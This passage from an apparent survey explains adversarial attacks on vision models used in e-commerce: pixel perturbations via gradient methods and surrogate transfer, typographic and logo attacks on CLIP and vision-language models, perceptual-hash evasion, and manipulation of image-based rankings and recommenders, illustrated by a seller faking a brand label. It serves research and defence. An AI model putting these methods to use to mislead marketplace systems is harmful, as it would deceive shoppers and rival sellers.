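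The loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's answer is from the one the attacker wants. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the famous brand, which is about 4.6 at a probability of 1% and about 0.1 at 90%. Someone hiding a brand would instead raise the loss for the true brand.

The perturbation budget, *ε*, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208. It does not limit how many values change, so attackers normally change nearly all of them. The budget is only a rough guide to what people will notice, because a faint pattern shows up more on a plain background, which product photos often have, than on gravel.

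The standard way to find *δ* is projected gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The attacker's software computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back any change that has gone over the budget. It then repeats the process from the new image. The cutting back is the "projected" part. As a formula, each round is

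*δ* ← clip(*δ* − *α* · sign(∇ℓ), −*ε*, *ε*)

where *α* is the step size and "sign" keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient. The software also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The method is old by the standards of the field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, cite a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues for the single-step version and a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry for the repeated one.

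### Why tiny changes add up

A simplified classifier shows how changes too small to notice can affect the result. Suppose it takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the small maker's lead over the famous brand. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.001. For the white trainers the lead is 3 points, which in a typical classifier with only these two brands means a probability of about 95% for the small maker.

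An attacker who knows the weights lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the lead by only about 0.00003 points. But all 150,528 changes push the same way, so the lead falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

The famous brand is now 1.7 points ahead, and its probability has gone from about 5% to about 85%.

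Now suppose someone changes every value by the same 8/255 but tosses a coin each time to decide between up and down. About half the changes help the famous brand and half hurt it, so they nearly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

which is about 388 times smaller, and the lead stays at 3.0. Both altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet only the first changes the brand. A classifier can therefore cope well with random camera noise and still fail on a computed change.

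The seller's margin is not large, however. A budget of 5/255 would move the lead by 2.95 points, which is just too little. White trainers are also harder to alter, because white pixels can't get any brighter. If the whole photo were pure white and half the weights called for brighter pixels, half the changes would be impossible and the shift would drop to about 2.4 points. With a real photo of white shoes on a white background, the shift would be somewhere between 2.4 and the full 4.7 points.

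Real classifiers pass the image through many layers, but over a small range of pixel values they often behave roughly like a single weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. Because this approximation holds only for small changes, the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

### Aiming at another picture

The loss above assumes a fixed list of brands. Many search systems have no such list and compare embeddings instead. Against these, an attacker can pick a target picture, such as the famous shoe's official photo, and change the photo of the trainers until the two embeddings lie close together. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a study from ETH Zurich, write the problem in a form equivalent to

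maximise Σₖ cos(*fₖ*(*x* + *δ*), *fₖ*(target)), with the same limit on *δ*

Each *fₖ* is a different image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into an embedding, and cos is cosine similarity. The target can also be a phrase, since models such as CLIP embed pictures and text in the same space.

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack: Query with a Flower to Retrieve the Tower* (2019) applied the idea to image search to protect users' privacy. A user uploads a picture that looks like a flower and gets back photographs of a tower, while the search engine keeps only the flower picture.

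A seller has the advantage of not needing to know which brands the system recognises. If the embedding of a pair of trainers is close to those of a famous brand's shoes, the system could label them as that brand.

### Models the attacker cannot see

Both methods need the gradient, which requires access to the model. Google and Amazon do not release the models behind their search engines, so an attacker computes the change on a public model, called a surrogate, and relies on it transferring to the hidden one.

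Transfer probably happens because models trained on similar pictures rely on similar features. It can fail when a change exploits a quirk that only the surrogate has. Using several surrogates makes this failure less likely, because the change has to work on all of them.

Laboratory results can make transfer look easier than it is. Xu and colleagues compared six earlier methods against standard image classifiers at a budget of 32/255. With surrogates trained on the same image collection as the targets, the methods' average success rates ranged from 28% to 67%. The rates for the three strongest methods fell to between 9% and 28% when the surrogate was a CLIP model, which was trained on other data. An outsider attacking a marketplace would also have to use surrogates trained on different data from the target.

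Xu and colleagues designed UnivIntruder for that case. It needs one public CLIP model and a public collection of pictures, and it never contacts the system under attack. It produces a single pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph. The attacker describes the target in words, such as "hen", and lists the classes that the system should not choose.

The computation compares how a picture's embedding moves when the pattern is added with how the text embedding moves from, say, "monkey" to "hen", and adjusts the pattern until the two movements point the same way. Subtracting the starting points removes whatever the practice pictures have in common, such as a slight blue tint, so the pattern doesn't need to correct for it. UnivIntruder averaged 69.7% on the same group of classifiers at 32/255, but only 30.4% at 16/255.

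Attacks that match embeddings directly can also transfer to other models. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures, matching each one to each of the other nine within a budget of 8/255, which gave 90 images. They then asked four commercial vision-language models to identify the person. Depending on the model, the answer failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended person in 22% to 54%. The test used faces rather than products, but the gap supports the expectation that hiding a brand is easier than making a model see a particular other one.

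The lower figures may understate what a patient attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test several versions privately and publish only one that works. If each version had an independent 22% chance of working, ten versions would give a 92% chance of at least one success. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since some pairs of pictures may never work.

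Printed words make the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures with prominent text, such as a medicine box, needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, which they attribute to the models' strong ability to read text. When they altered only the photo in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. If the small maker prints its own name in large letters on the side of the trainers, an invisible change to the rest of the picture may not be enough.

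An attacker can also learn from the hidden system's outputs, but this takes many queries without a good starting point. Xu and colleagues put the usual number at 10,000 to 50,000 when the system returns only a label and the attacker wants a specific one. In a laboratory test, a query-based attack needed 10,522 queries on average, and 2,350 when it started from UnivIntruder's pattern.

Researchers have also tried such attacks on commercial services. *QAIR (2021)* attacked Bing Visual Search with at most 200 queries, but under a loose limit on pixel changes of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. It aimed only to push the results away from what the picture showed, so it is more relevant to hiding a product than to claiming a brand. The same is true of *Beyond Deceptive Flatness (2025)*, which sent 60 images made on one public model to Baidu's cloud service and counted any wrong label as a success.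 *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations (2026)* tested a newer method on four image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision and Baidu's.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Platforms rarely pass an uploaded photograph to a model unchanged. They may shrink it, crop it around the product and compress it, and each step can damage the pixel pattern computed to mislead the classifier.

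Suppose a platform shrinks a photograph from 448 by 448 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of four pixels. If the four changes in a block all go the same way, the full change remains. If their directions are random, the typical change is half as large. If two go up and two go down, they cancel out. Cropping shifts the pattern away from the positions the attacker computed it for, and may cut part of it off. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail the most, including patterns that vary from one pixel to the next.

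Attackers deal with this by including the damage when they compute the pattern. At each step, UnivIntruder randomly rotates, shifts, scales, flips or partly covers the picture, so the pattern can't depend on exact positions. This was the most important part of the method. Without it, the success rate on four families of ImageNet classifiers fell from 63–85% to 0.4–11.5%. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a standard test.

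Xu and colleagues also compressed and blurred their altered pictures and measured how far the CLIP embeddings moved. They moved about as much as those of ordinary pictures. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the test does not directly measure how often the wrong label survives on a platform that processes images in its own way.

Robust patterns may also be easier to see. Zhang and colleagues report that changes computed on CLIP models tend to leave visible traces, even at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, and especially in high-resolution pictures. They suggest that these traces may partly explain why the changes transfer so well. Shoppers often zoom in on product photos, so a seller might not be able to make a change that is both reliable and invisible.

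### Tests on live image search

The best evidence on real search services comes from Xu and colleagues. They took 100 random ImageNet photographs, added a pattern meant to make classifiers label them "hen" at a budget of 16/255, and uploaded them by hand to the image search of Google, Baidu, and the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD.

The strict measure of success required a result that clearly belonged to the target, such as a hen or a breed of hen. The broad measure also accepted other birds and objects that looked somewhat like a hen, such as a plate with a hen pattern. The strict success rate was above 40% on all four services.

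| Service | Success by the broad measure |
| --- | --- |
| Google | 53% |
| Baidu | 84% |
| Taobao | 68% |
| JD | 79% |

Each figure is based on 100 pictures, so chance alone could move it by up to about ten points either way. Even so, the gap to earlier methods is wide. Four of them, tested the same way, reached 6% to 12% on Google and at most 23% on any of the services.

One picture showed a small monkey behind a wire fence. Google and Baidu recognised the monkey in the original, while Taobao and JD, as shopping sites, matched the picture to safety nets. With the pattern added, Google returned a Wyandotte (a breed of chicken) and JD returned a chicken.

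Ten volunteers who knew this field of research judged nearly all the pictures normal at a perturbation size of 16/255, and rated the pattern invisible in 64.5% of them. Ordinary shoppers would know less about what to look for, but the volunteers did not see enlarged product photos on white backgrounds, where the pattern might be easier to notice.

The same pictures also worked on vision-language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the hen in 80% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and GPT-4o in 54%. These figures include answers that also named the real object, and the models named only the hen in 52%, 34% and 16% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all three, but Zhang and colleagues had similar success against later ones in 2026. In one case, altering a photo of a cheap watch got the watch a shopping recommendation.

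Brands can be much harder to tell apart than everyday objects. A hen looks very different from a monkey, whereas two brands of white trainers may differ only in the stitching. The broad measure would not help the seller, because a "similar" result would be another company's shoe.

Fine distinctions also seem harder to fake. In Xu and colleagues' laboratory tests at 32/255, the pattern for "hen" succeeded 69.7% of the time on average and the one for "Labrador retriever" only 23.0%. They explain that some classes depend on features, such as particular colours, that a small change can't easily copy. A brand with a striking logo or colour scheme might therefore be a difficult target too. But the seller only wants to make one shoe look like another, which could be easier. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

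The other limitation is that Xu and colleagues uploaded the altered pictures as searches, as a shopper might, so each picture changed one page of results and not the stored listings. Zhang and colleagues also searched with an altered picture, a photo of Donald Trump changed to match Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. A seller needs the altered picture to mislead the software when it stores the listing, where the photo may also have to outweigh the title and other product data.

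### Altered pictures inside the index

An attacker can change either the query or the items in the index. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense (2020)* gives the example of a malicious seller who changes items in the index. The seller alters a product photo so that its embedding moves closer to certain searches, or alters a rival's photo so that its embedding moves away from them.

In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) added altered pictures to an index of photographs of people, in a search engine they had built themselves. When a user types "tennis player", the engine finds matching pictures and then reorders them so that the top results include a fair mix of skin tones and genders. The reordering algorithm came from Shopify, which had used it to rank images. It uses image embeddings rather than labels for skin tone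 or gender.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to alter photographs so that public models would misjudge a person's skin tone or gender. They did not use the search engine to compute the changes, and they limited the change to each pixel value to 10 steps out of 255. The trained network can alter any new photograph in a single pass, which would suit a seller with thousands of listings.

The altered pictures also misled the reordering step, which used different models. When a fifth of the pictures relevant to a search were altered, light-skinned men gained about 30% in estimated attention relative to the group that did worst. The estimate assumes that the first result gets 36% of users' attention and that each later one gets less. The relevance of the results changed by less than 0.7%, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

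This shows that a picture altered before indexing can affect later searches, even when the attacker knows nothing about the engine. But the attackers had little control over who benefited. Making dark-skinned men look light-skinned to the software helped light-skinned men, and so did making light-skinned men look dark-skinned. The engine bases its ranking on all the pictures together, so a wrong label may not have the effect the attacker intended.

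Ghosh and colleagues also did not attack the part of the engine that matches pictures to the user's words. A seller who falsely claims a brand has to fool that part, or whatever writes the labels it uses, because the white trainers must appear in a search they don't fit. The seller's task is easier in another way, since one mislabelled listing may be enough, while changing the mix of a whole results page takes many altered pictures.

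### Image fingerprints

Some systems look for copies of a picture by comparing short codes called perceptual hashes. The codes are designed so that a resized or compressed copy gets nearly the same code as the original. One common version, pHash, uses 64 bits. The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ.

Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, set up a test search engine that matched two pictures if fewer than about 20% of the bits in their 64-bit hashes differed. Slightly trimming, tilting or stretching a photo changed only about 10% of the bits. They then computed small changes to photos meant to flip at least 20 bits, and the engine almost always failed to find the original.

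Real search engines resisted the attack better at first. In a trial with five photographs of faces, Google showed a true match among its top ten results for at least four, whichever version of the attack the researchers used. They then strengthened the changes and tested 50 photographs. The table gives the share for which each engine showed a true match in the top ten.

| Search engine | Original photo | Altered photo |
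| --- | --- | --- |
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |

Bing's result is less meaningful than it seems because Bing found only a third of the original photos. Yandex, a Russian search engine, returned many more results for the altered photos, but 90% of them were irrelevant. The stronger attack also stretched each picture horizontally by about a quarter before cropping it. People may not notice this in a stranger's face, but a shopper might well notice it in a familiar shoe. These results are all from 2021, and the search engines may have changed since.

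Breaking a fingerprint match hides where a picture came from, which could help a scam shop disguise a copied photo. The seller of the white trainers instead needs a new match with a particular famous shoe, and Hao and colleagues did not try to create such a match.

### No test of brand labels in a live index

There seems to be no research paper in which someone altered a product photo, placed it in a live search engine's index and checked which brand the engine recorded. A company may have run such a test without publishing it, or described it elsewhere.

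The phishing tests by Ji and colleagues are more relevant to brands, since they included computed perturbations to logos as well as visible changes, but they targeted phishing detectors, which do not build a search index.

Ethics may explain part of the gap, since a mislabelled listing in a real shop could mislead customers, and researchers have taken care to avoid such harm. Hao and colleagues searched for their altered photos after the experiment, and again three months later, to check that no engine had indexed them. Xu and colleagues used only pictures where a wrong answer would cost no one money, and Ghosh and colleagues did not attack any deployed search engine. A marketplace could avoid this risk by testing altered photos on a private copy of its own catalogue.

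## Visible changes: printed text, borrowed logos and restyled photographs

Visible changes are more likely than computed pixel patterns to survive when a platform shrinks or compresses a photograph, and attackers often don't need a surrogate model to make them. They also look like ordinary marketing, which makes intent to deceive hard to prove.

Besides the fashion seller, Schneider and Apruzzese imagine someone selling a house on a marketplace whose software estimates prices from photographs. The seller shows the house in lighting that could never occur there. This may raise the software's estimate and, unlike an invisible change, also persuade buyers that the price is fair.

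The more explicit a change to a product photograph is, the harder it is to defend as ordinary marketing. Software often responds strongly to written words, but a reviewer can read them too, and a famous maker's name added to a photograph of another company's trainers is hard to pass off as retouching. Softer lighting is easy to explain as retouching, but there is much less evidence that it can change a brand label.

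### Words in the picture

OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP was trained on pictures from the web and their captions. Training pulled the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Many web captions repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a poster or a shoebox, so the model could match these pairs by recognising the text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) is the usual source for this explanation.

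*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to words associated with it. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The researchers also put handwritten labels on household objects. In the best-known case, CLIP identified an apple with a note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The word "trash" changed less than 8% of the pixels but made the model classify the photographs as "waste container" 95.4% of the time. The word "shark" made it classify them as "great white shark" 62.2% of the time. OpenAI wrote that the method requires only pen and paper.

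CLIP had to pick one label from a fixed list, so the "iPod" label doesn't prove that it failed to detect the apple. But the brand field in a product listing usually holds only one value too.

The best models have become much harder to fool this way. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words, such as a clock beside a note saying "taxi", and made a copy of each with the word covered. The models had to choose between the object and the word.

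Across 99 CLIP-type models, the words on the notes cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so this model chose the word on the note more often than the object's name. Larger notes reduced accuracy more.

Larger vision-language models did better. GPT-4o fell only from 99.5% to 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%, and stronger models have since replaced both. But Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 99.1% to 52.0%. Two versions of LLaVA, another open model, use the same CLIP image encoder with language parts of different sizes. With the words visible, the smaller version scored 58.0% and the larger one 84.9%, so a better language part can apparently make up for some of the encoder's weakness.

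The operator of a search engine with billions of listings may choose a small model that takes little compute over the strongest one. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that CLIP-type encoders still underlie many larger vision-language models. Accuracy also depends on training data. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of one design that differed only in their training data, accuracy with the words visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. An outsider usually can't know which kind of model a marketplace uses.

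In late 2026, written words could still override the rest of the picture in every CLIP variant tested in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Suppressing the parts of the network that carry written words improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, and lowered it by at most 1% on ordinary pictures. This works for naming objects, where the words are a distraction. But a system that identifies brands has to read, because the name on the box is often the best evidence of who made the product. It needs to work out whether the words belong to the product, which is harder than ignoring them.

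Attackers can also make misleading text blend into an image. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an earlier system called SceneTAP, which used a language model to choose wording and positions that would look natural in a scene. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models of its time, even when the text was physically placed in a real scene. Product photographs often carry slogans and size charts, so a misleading word may stand out less there than in other photographs.

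### Product titles printed on photographs

Jenq and Shen (2026) used the same weakness to make product search more accurate. In *Enhancing Multimodal Product Retrieval in E-Commerce by Reversing Typographic Attacks*, they printed true product titles on photographs before computing the embeddings. Buyers never saw the printed versions. The preprint, *Turning Adversaries into Allies* (2025), gives the detailed results.

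The data came from a large online marketplace and covered about 140,000 sneakers, 48,000 handbags and 400,000 basketball trading cards. A person had identified the one correct match for each test search. A language model condensed long listings into a short title, and software printed it in the largest type that would fit. The table shows how often the correct product came first when the system compared only images, without and then with the printed titles.

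| Model | Sneakers | Handbags | Trading cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 21.9% → 27.9% | 4.5% → 8.1% | 16.2% → 20.9% |
| SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective | 45.5% → 75.2% | 12.5% → 29.1% | 55.9% → 67.6% |
| DINOv3, trained on images without captions | 16.2% → 17.5% | 8.9% → 7.5% | 39.8% → 41.0% |

DINOv3 barely changed, which fits the explanation that models learn from captions to give weight to written words. Text size also mattered, and on handbags the gap between small and large type reached 15 points for SigLIP. Colour and position made little difference for most models. A dishonest seller would therefore want large type, which buyers and reviewers are also most likely to notice.

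The gains shrank when the system also used the title as ordinary text. SigLIP then improved by only about three points in each category, for example from 76.8% to 80.1% on sneakers. Words in a picture may therefore matter most when the software has little other text to use.

These figures overstate what a seller could achieve by printing a false brand name on a photograph. Jenq and Shen printed titles on both the search pictures and the catalogue pictures, so part of the gain may come from matching one printed title with another. A shopper's own photo of a shoe has no title printed on it. Jenq and Shen also used only true titles, so they did not test words that contradict the listing.

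The method could even help a dishonest seller who does not alter the photograph. It prints text from the listing on the picture, so if the seller types a false brand, the marketplace's own software would add that brand name and move the picture's embedding towards that brand.

### Logos, props and backgrounds

A logo can mislead a model even when it contains no words. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extracted about 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from a large collection of captioned web pictures. They pasted these onto photographs, each at a tenth of the photograph's size, and kept those that most often pushed a model towards a chosen wrong answer. They counted a success only if the model still got the photograph right with the same spot blanked out, so the item can't have worked just by covering something important.

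Success rates reached 90%, and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without text. Items that Qraitem and colleagues found with one model often worked on others, although less well on SigLIP.

The models had picked up loose associations from the web. Brown logos made them more likely to say that a person had brown hair, and medical symbols to call someone a senior. Qraitem and colleagues also had the models name countries and types of aircraft, but did not test product brands. A famous shoe logo should point to its own brand more directly than a brown logo points to brown hair, so a logo beside the plain white trainers might work at least as well.

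According to *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025), vision-language models often report text in logos that contain none. Flipping, rotating or blurring the logo did not stop this, and covering part of it had the strongest effect. A blurred logo on a box in the background could therefore still add a brand name to a product's record.

The risk of a wrong label depends on what the platform asks its model. One test in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model a product image and a long list of brands, including Nike, Gucci and Chanel, and allows only a brand name or a dash as the answer. If the image shows unmarked trainers beside a famous brand's shoebox, the model can't explain in that format why the brand is uncertain.

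*CrossCheck-Bench* (2025) contains a more careful question. The model receives a product's title and a brand that software has detected, and has to choose between four possibilities:

- the brand is the product's main brand;
- the brand is really there but irrelevant, for example in the background;
- the product is "piggybacked" on the brand, for example because the brand doesn't make such goods;
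- the detection is a mistake.

The shoebox belongs under the second or third answer. A listing system that checks only which brand appears in the picture would treat the box like a logo on the shoe.

Props and settings without any logo may also affect the label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on real-world pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading associations. No published test seems to measure how often a brand's typical setting, such as its usual studio background, makes a model assign that brand to another company's product.

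*From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, includes a prompt that instructs a model to identify brands by silhouette, colour scheme, materials and trade dress (the overall look that buyers associate with a maker) as well as by logos and text. Such a model could attribute a photograph with no logo to a famous brand, and a seller might try to exploit this by restyling the picture.

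### Restyling towards another product

Schneider and Apruzzese tested a form of restyling in which software moves a picture part of the way towards a picture of another product. Call the original *X*ₒ, the target *X*ₜ and the result *X*ₐ. The attacker wants a classifier to give *X*ₐ the target's label, while keeping it close to the original:

‖*X*ₒ − *X*ₐ‖ < *η*

The distance on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels, and *η* is the limit.

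The simplest approach is to mix the pixels:

*X*ₐ = *b* · *X*ₒ + (1 − *b*) · *X*ₜ

Here *b* is between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the smallest *b* that the limit allows. The result looks like a double exposure, with both the shoe and the T-shirt visible.

Schneider and Apruzzese therefore mixed encoded versions of the pictures instead. They trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder *E* that turns a picture into a set of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. Mixing the two sets of numbers and decoding the result can give a single garment with features of both:

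*X*ₐ = decode(*b* · *E*(*X*ₒ) + (1 − *b*) · *E*(*X*ₜ))

They also simplified one of the two pictures before mixing them. They ran it through the classifier under attack and trained another decoder to rebuild it from the signals in one of the classifier's later layers. Details that the classifier doesn't use, such as an unusual pattern, come out blurred or averaged. Average-looking pictures are easier to rebuild accurately, which leaves more of the distance limit for moving towards the target.

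A binary search then finds *b*. It starts halfway, decodes the mixture and measures its distance from the original. If the distance is within the limit, the search moves towards the target, and otherwise it moves back. It stops when the remaining range is narrower than 0.01, which takes seven steps. The printed algorithm reverses the two moves, but the experiment must have used the correct ones, because the reported distances are just under the limit.

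The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. Schneider and Apruzzese enlarged the pictures slightly, rescaled their pixel values and set the limit on the change at 15. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 1,024 pixels, would move each pixel by about 0.47 standard deviations. That is very roughly 40 steps out of 255, compared with the 8 steps common in work on invisible changes.

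The classifier labeled more than 90% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows how often it and two other networks were still right on the altered ones.

| Mixing method | Attacked network (VGG-11) | VGG-13 | ResNet-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| The classifier's own signals | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Autoencoder, simplified target | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| Autoencoder, simplified original | 53% | 53% | 51% |

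Mixing pixels fooled the networks most often, but people can easily see the changes. The two autoencoder methods succeeded less often but produced more natural pictures.

These figures give only the share of correct answers. With the better autoencoder method, the attacked network mislabelled 47% of the pictures, but some of those may not have received the target label. A seller claiming a brand needs that specific label, and the success rate for it was at most 47%.

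The quality of the altered pictures varied. In one good example, the classifier labelled a boot a "sandal" after the alteration slightly darkened its upper part and added a small black area. Turning a shoe into a T-shirt could produce a picture that showed nothing recognisable. Schneider and Apruzzese judged the pictures themselves and reported no test with other viewers. They also had to smooth all the pictures beforehand, because the method would otherwise have failed on unusual items such as clothes with irregular dots.

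The experiment illustrates the fashion seller's scenario but does not demonstrate it. The original pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, too small to show stitching or a readable logo. Telling a boot from a sandal is also a different problem from telling apart two makers' white trainers.

If restyling adds a famous shoe's stripes or changes the shape of the sole, buyers will send the trainers back. To look honest, an edit could change only the lighting, camera angle and background to make them more like those in the famous brand's photographs, and the Fashion-MNIST pictures contain almost no information about these.

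## Effects on rankings and on AI shopping assistants

A wrong brand label helps the seller of the plain white trainers only if it changes what shoppers see, for example by putting the trainers on the first page of results for the famous brand. If hundreds of genuine shoes rank above them, hardly anyone will scroll down far enough to see them.

A seller can also gain when the system doesn't mislabel the product's brand. Photo search can place a lookalike beside a famous shoe, as on Pailitao, and an AI shopping assistant can recommend a cheap watch because it looks expensive. Researchers who attack rankings and assistants therefore usually try to change the final list or recommendation and ignore the brand label.

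### Why rankings differ from labels

A brand classifier labels each photo separately, based on how strongly the photo matches each brand. A photo's place in a ranking also depends on the search query and on every competing photo.

Suppose a marketplace scores products from 0 to 1 for how well they match a search for the famous brand, and shows ten per page. The white trainers score 0.60 and the tenth product scores 0.74. Altering the photo raises the trainers to 0.72, which closes most of the gap but leaves them on the second page. A month later the brand withdraws a few models, and the tenth product now scores 0.71. The trainers reach the first page without any further change to their photo. If the brand had launched twenty new models instead, the trainers would have ranked even lower.

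*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* gives a formula for attacking a ranking. Let *d*(*q*, *c*) be the distance between the embeddings of a search picture *q* and the seller's photo *c*. The seller's product comes ahead of a rival *x* when *d*(*q*, *c*) is smaller than *d*(*q*, *x*). The attacker therefore minimises

Σ_q Σₓ max(0, *d*(*q*, *c*) − *d*(*q*, *x*))

over the searches and rivals that matter, with the usual limit on pixel changes. Each rival that is still ahead adds its lead to the sum, and each rival that is behind adds nothing. If the trainers are at a distance of 0.9 from a search picture and three rivals are at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. Moving the trainers to 0.7 takes them past one rival and cuts the sum to 0.2. Swapping the two distances gives the attack that pushes a rival's product down.

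The same paper reports a test on 120,000 eBay product photos in which the attacker had full access to the ranking model. Changing each pixel value by at most about 2.5 steps out of 255 moved a randomly chosen product from the middle of the list to the very top for one search picture. When a single change had to work for ten search pictures, the product ended up 2.6% of the way down the list on average, which would be 260th place in a list of 10,000. Pushing products down was easier. Products that started near the top fell almost to the bottom, whether the attack covered one search picture or ten.

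An outsider would have to alter pictures using one network and rely on the changes also working on another, which the researchers tested only on handwritten digits. The altered pictures did rise in the second network's ranking, but only to between 24% and 35% of the way down the list.

### New products in recommendation lists

Photographs matter most when the software knows little else about a product. A new listing has no sales, clicks or reviews, which researchers call the cold-start problem, so some recommendation systems rely on its picture instead. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, examined whether a dishonest seller could exploit this.

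The attacks targeted three recommendation systems. AlexRank ranks products higher when their photos resemble those of items the shopper has already chosen. VBPR combines patterns in many shoppers' choices with features from a ready-made image network. DVBPR trains its own image network on shoppers' choices. It represents each shopper and each photo as a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict how much the shopper will like the product.

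Liu and Larson designed an attack for each of three levels of knowledge:

- In the insider attack, the seller knows the numbers that represent every shopper and alters the photo to raise the predicted liking across all of them. This is unrealistic, but it shows how much damage is possible.
- In the expert attack, the seller has the image network but no data on shoppers. The seller picks a popular product as a "hook" and moves the photo's embedding towards the hook's.
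- In the semantic attack, the seller knows only which product is popular, and pastes a picture of it into the photo with a caption such as "match your jeans".

The data covered about 34,000 shoppers in Amazon's men's clothing section and about as many on Tradesy, a marketplace for second-hand fashion. Liu and Larson set aside 1,000 products on each site that no shopper had interacted with, to serve as new products. For each shopper, an ordinary system chose 1,000 suitable products, and the image-based system then ranked these together with one new product. The table gives the average share of Amazon shoppers who would have seen the new product in their top five. The hook was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans, and the budget for the insider and expert attacks was 32/255.

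| Photo of the new product | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Semantic attack | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.81% |
| Expert attack | 0.36% | 1.50% | 6.46% |
| Insider attack | 82.96% | 26.78% | 72.11% |

For comparison, a product that the shopper had chosen, but that the researchers had hidden from the system, reached the top five about 1.9% of the time. With DVBPR, the expert attack therefore got a new product into the top five more than three times as often.

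That figure depends on access to DVBPR's image network, which outsiders would seldom have because the platform trains it on its own shoppers' choices. AlexRank and VBPR use ready-made networks that anyone may be able to download, and the expert attack gained much less on them. The semantic attack needs no network, and on DVBPR it raised the number of shoppers reached from about 34 to about 620. Those numbers would be higher on larger sites, and a shopper who buys the shoes gets what the photo showed.

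The choice of hook also matters. On Tradesy, the hook was a grey coat that rarely appeared near the top of the recommendations. The expert attack still raised the share from 0.11% to 3.84% on DVBPR, but it did not help the seller on AlexRank. The semantic attack left the seller slightly worse off on both.

Smaller changes to the photo had smaller effects. In a test with 100 of the Amazon products, the expert attack on DVBPR put them in the top five for 5.54% of shoppers with changes of up to 32/255, 0.88% at 8/255 and 0.21% at 4/255, compared with 0.07% for the unaltered photos. Photos altered by up to 32/255 can look grainy. Liu and Larson argue that big platforms have too many new products for staff to check every picture, but they did not test whether grainy photos would put shoppers off.

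They also tried an earlier kind of attack, which alters the photo so that an image classifier labels the product as the most popular type of item (T-shirts on Amazon, suits on Tradesy). They ran two versions against all three systems on both sites. In seven of the twelve combinations, the product reached fewer top-five lists than before, and the largest gain was 1.8 percentage points. The classifier was a poor match for DVBPR's network, which explains some of the failures, but not those on AlexRank, which uses the same network as the classifier. A seller who gets the white trainers labelled as a famous brand could likewise gain little if the label barely affects the ranking.

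### Ten products ranked by a vision-language model

Newer systems can give a vision-language model the pictures and descriptions of several products and have it write a ranking. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, collected Amazon products in ten categories, such as mops, pushchairs and lipsticks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, lists of ten products, each list with a request such as one for a high-quality mop. Each product had a photo, a name that began with its brand, and a description that included the price.

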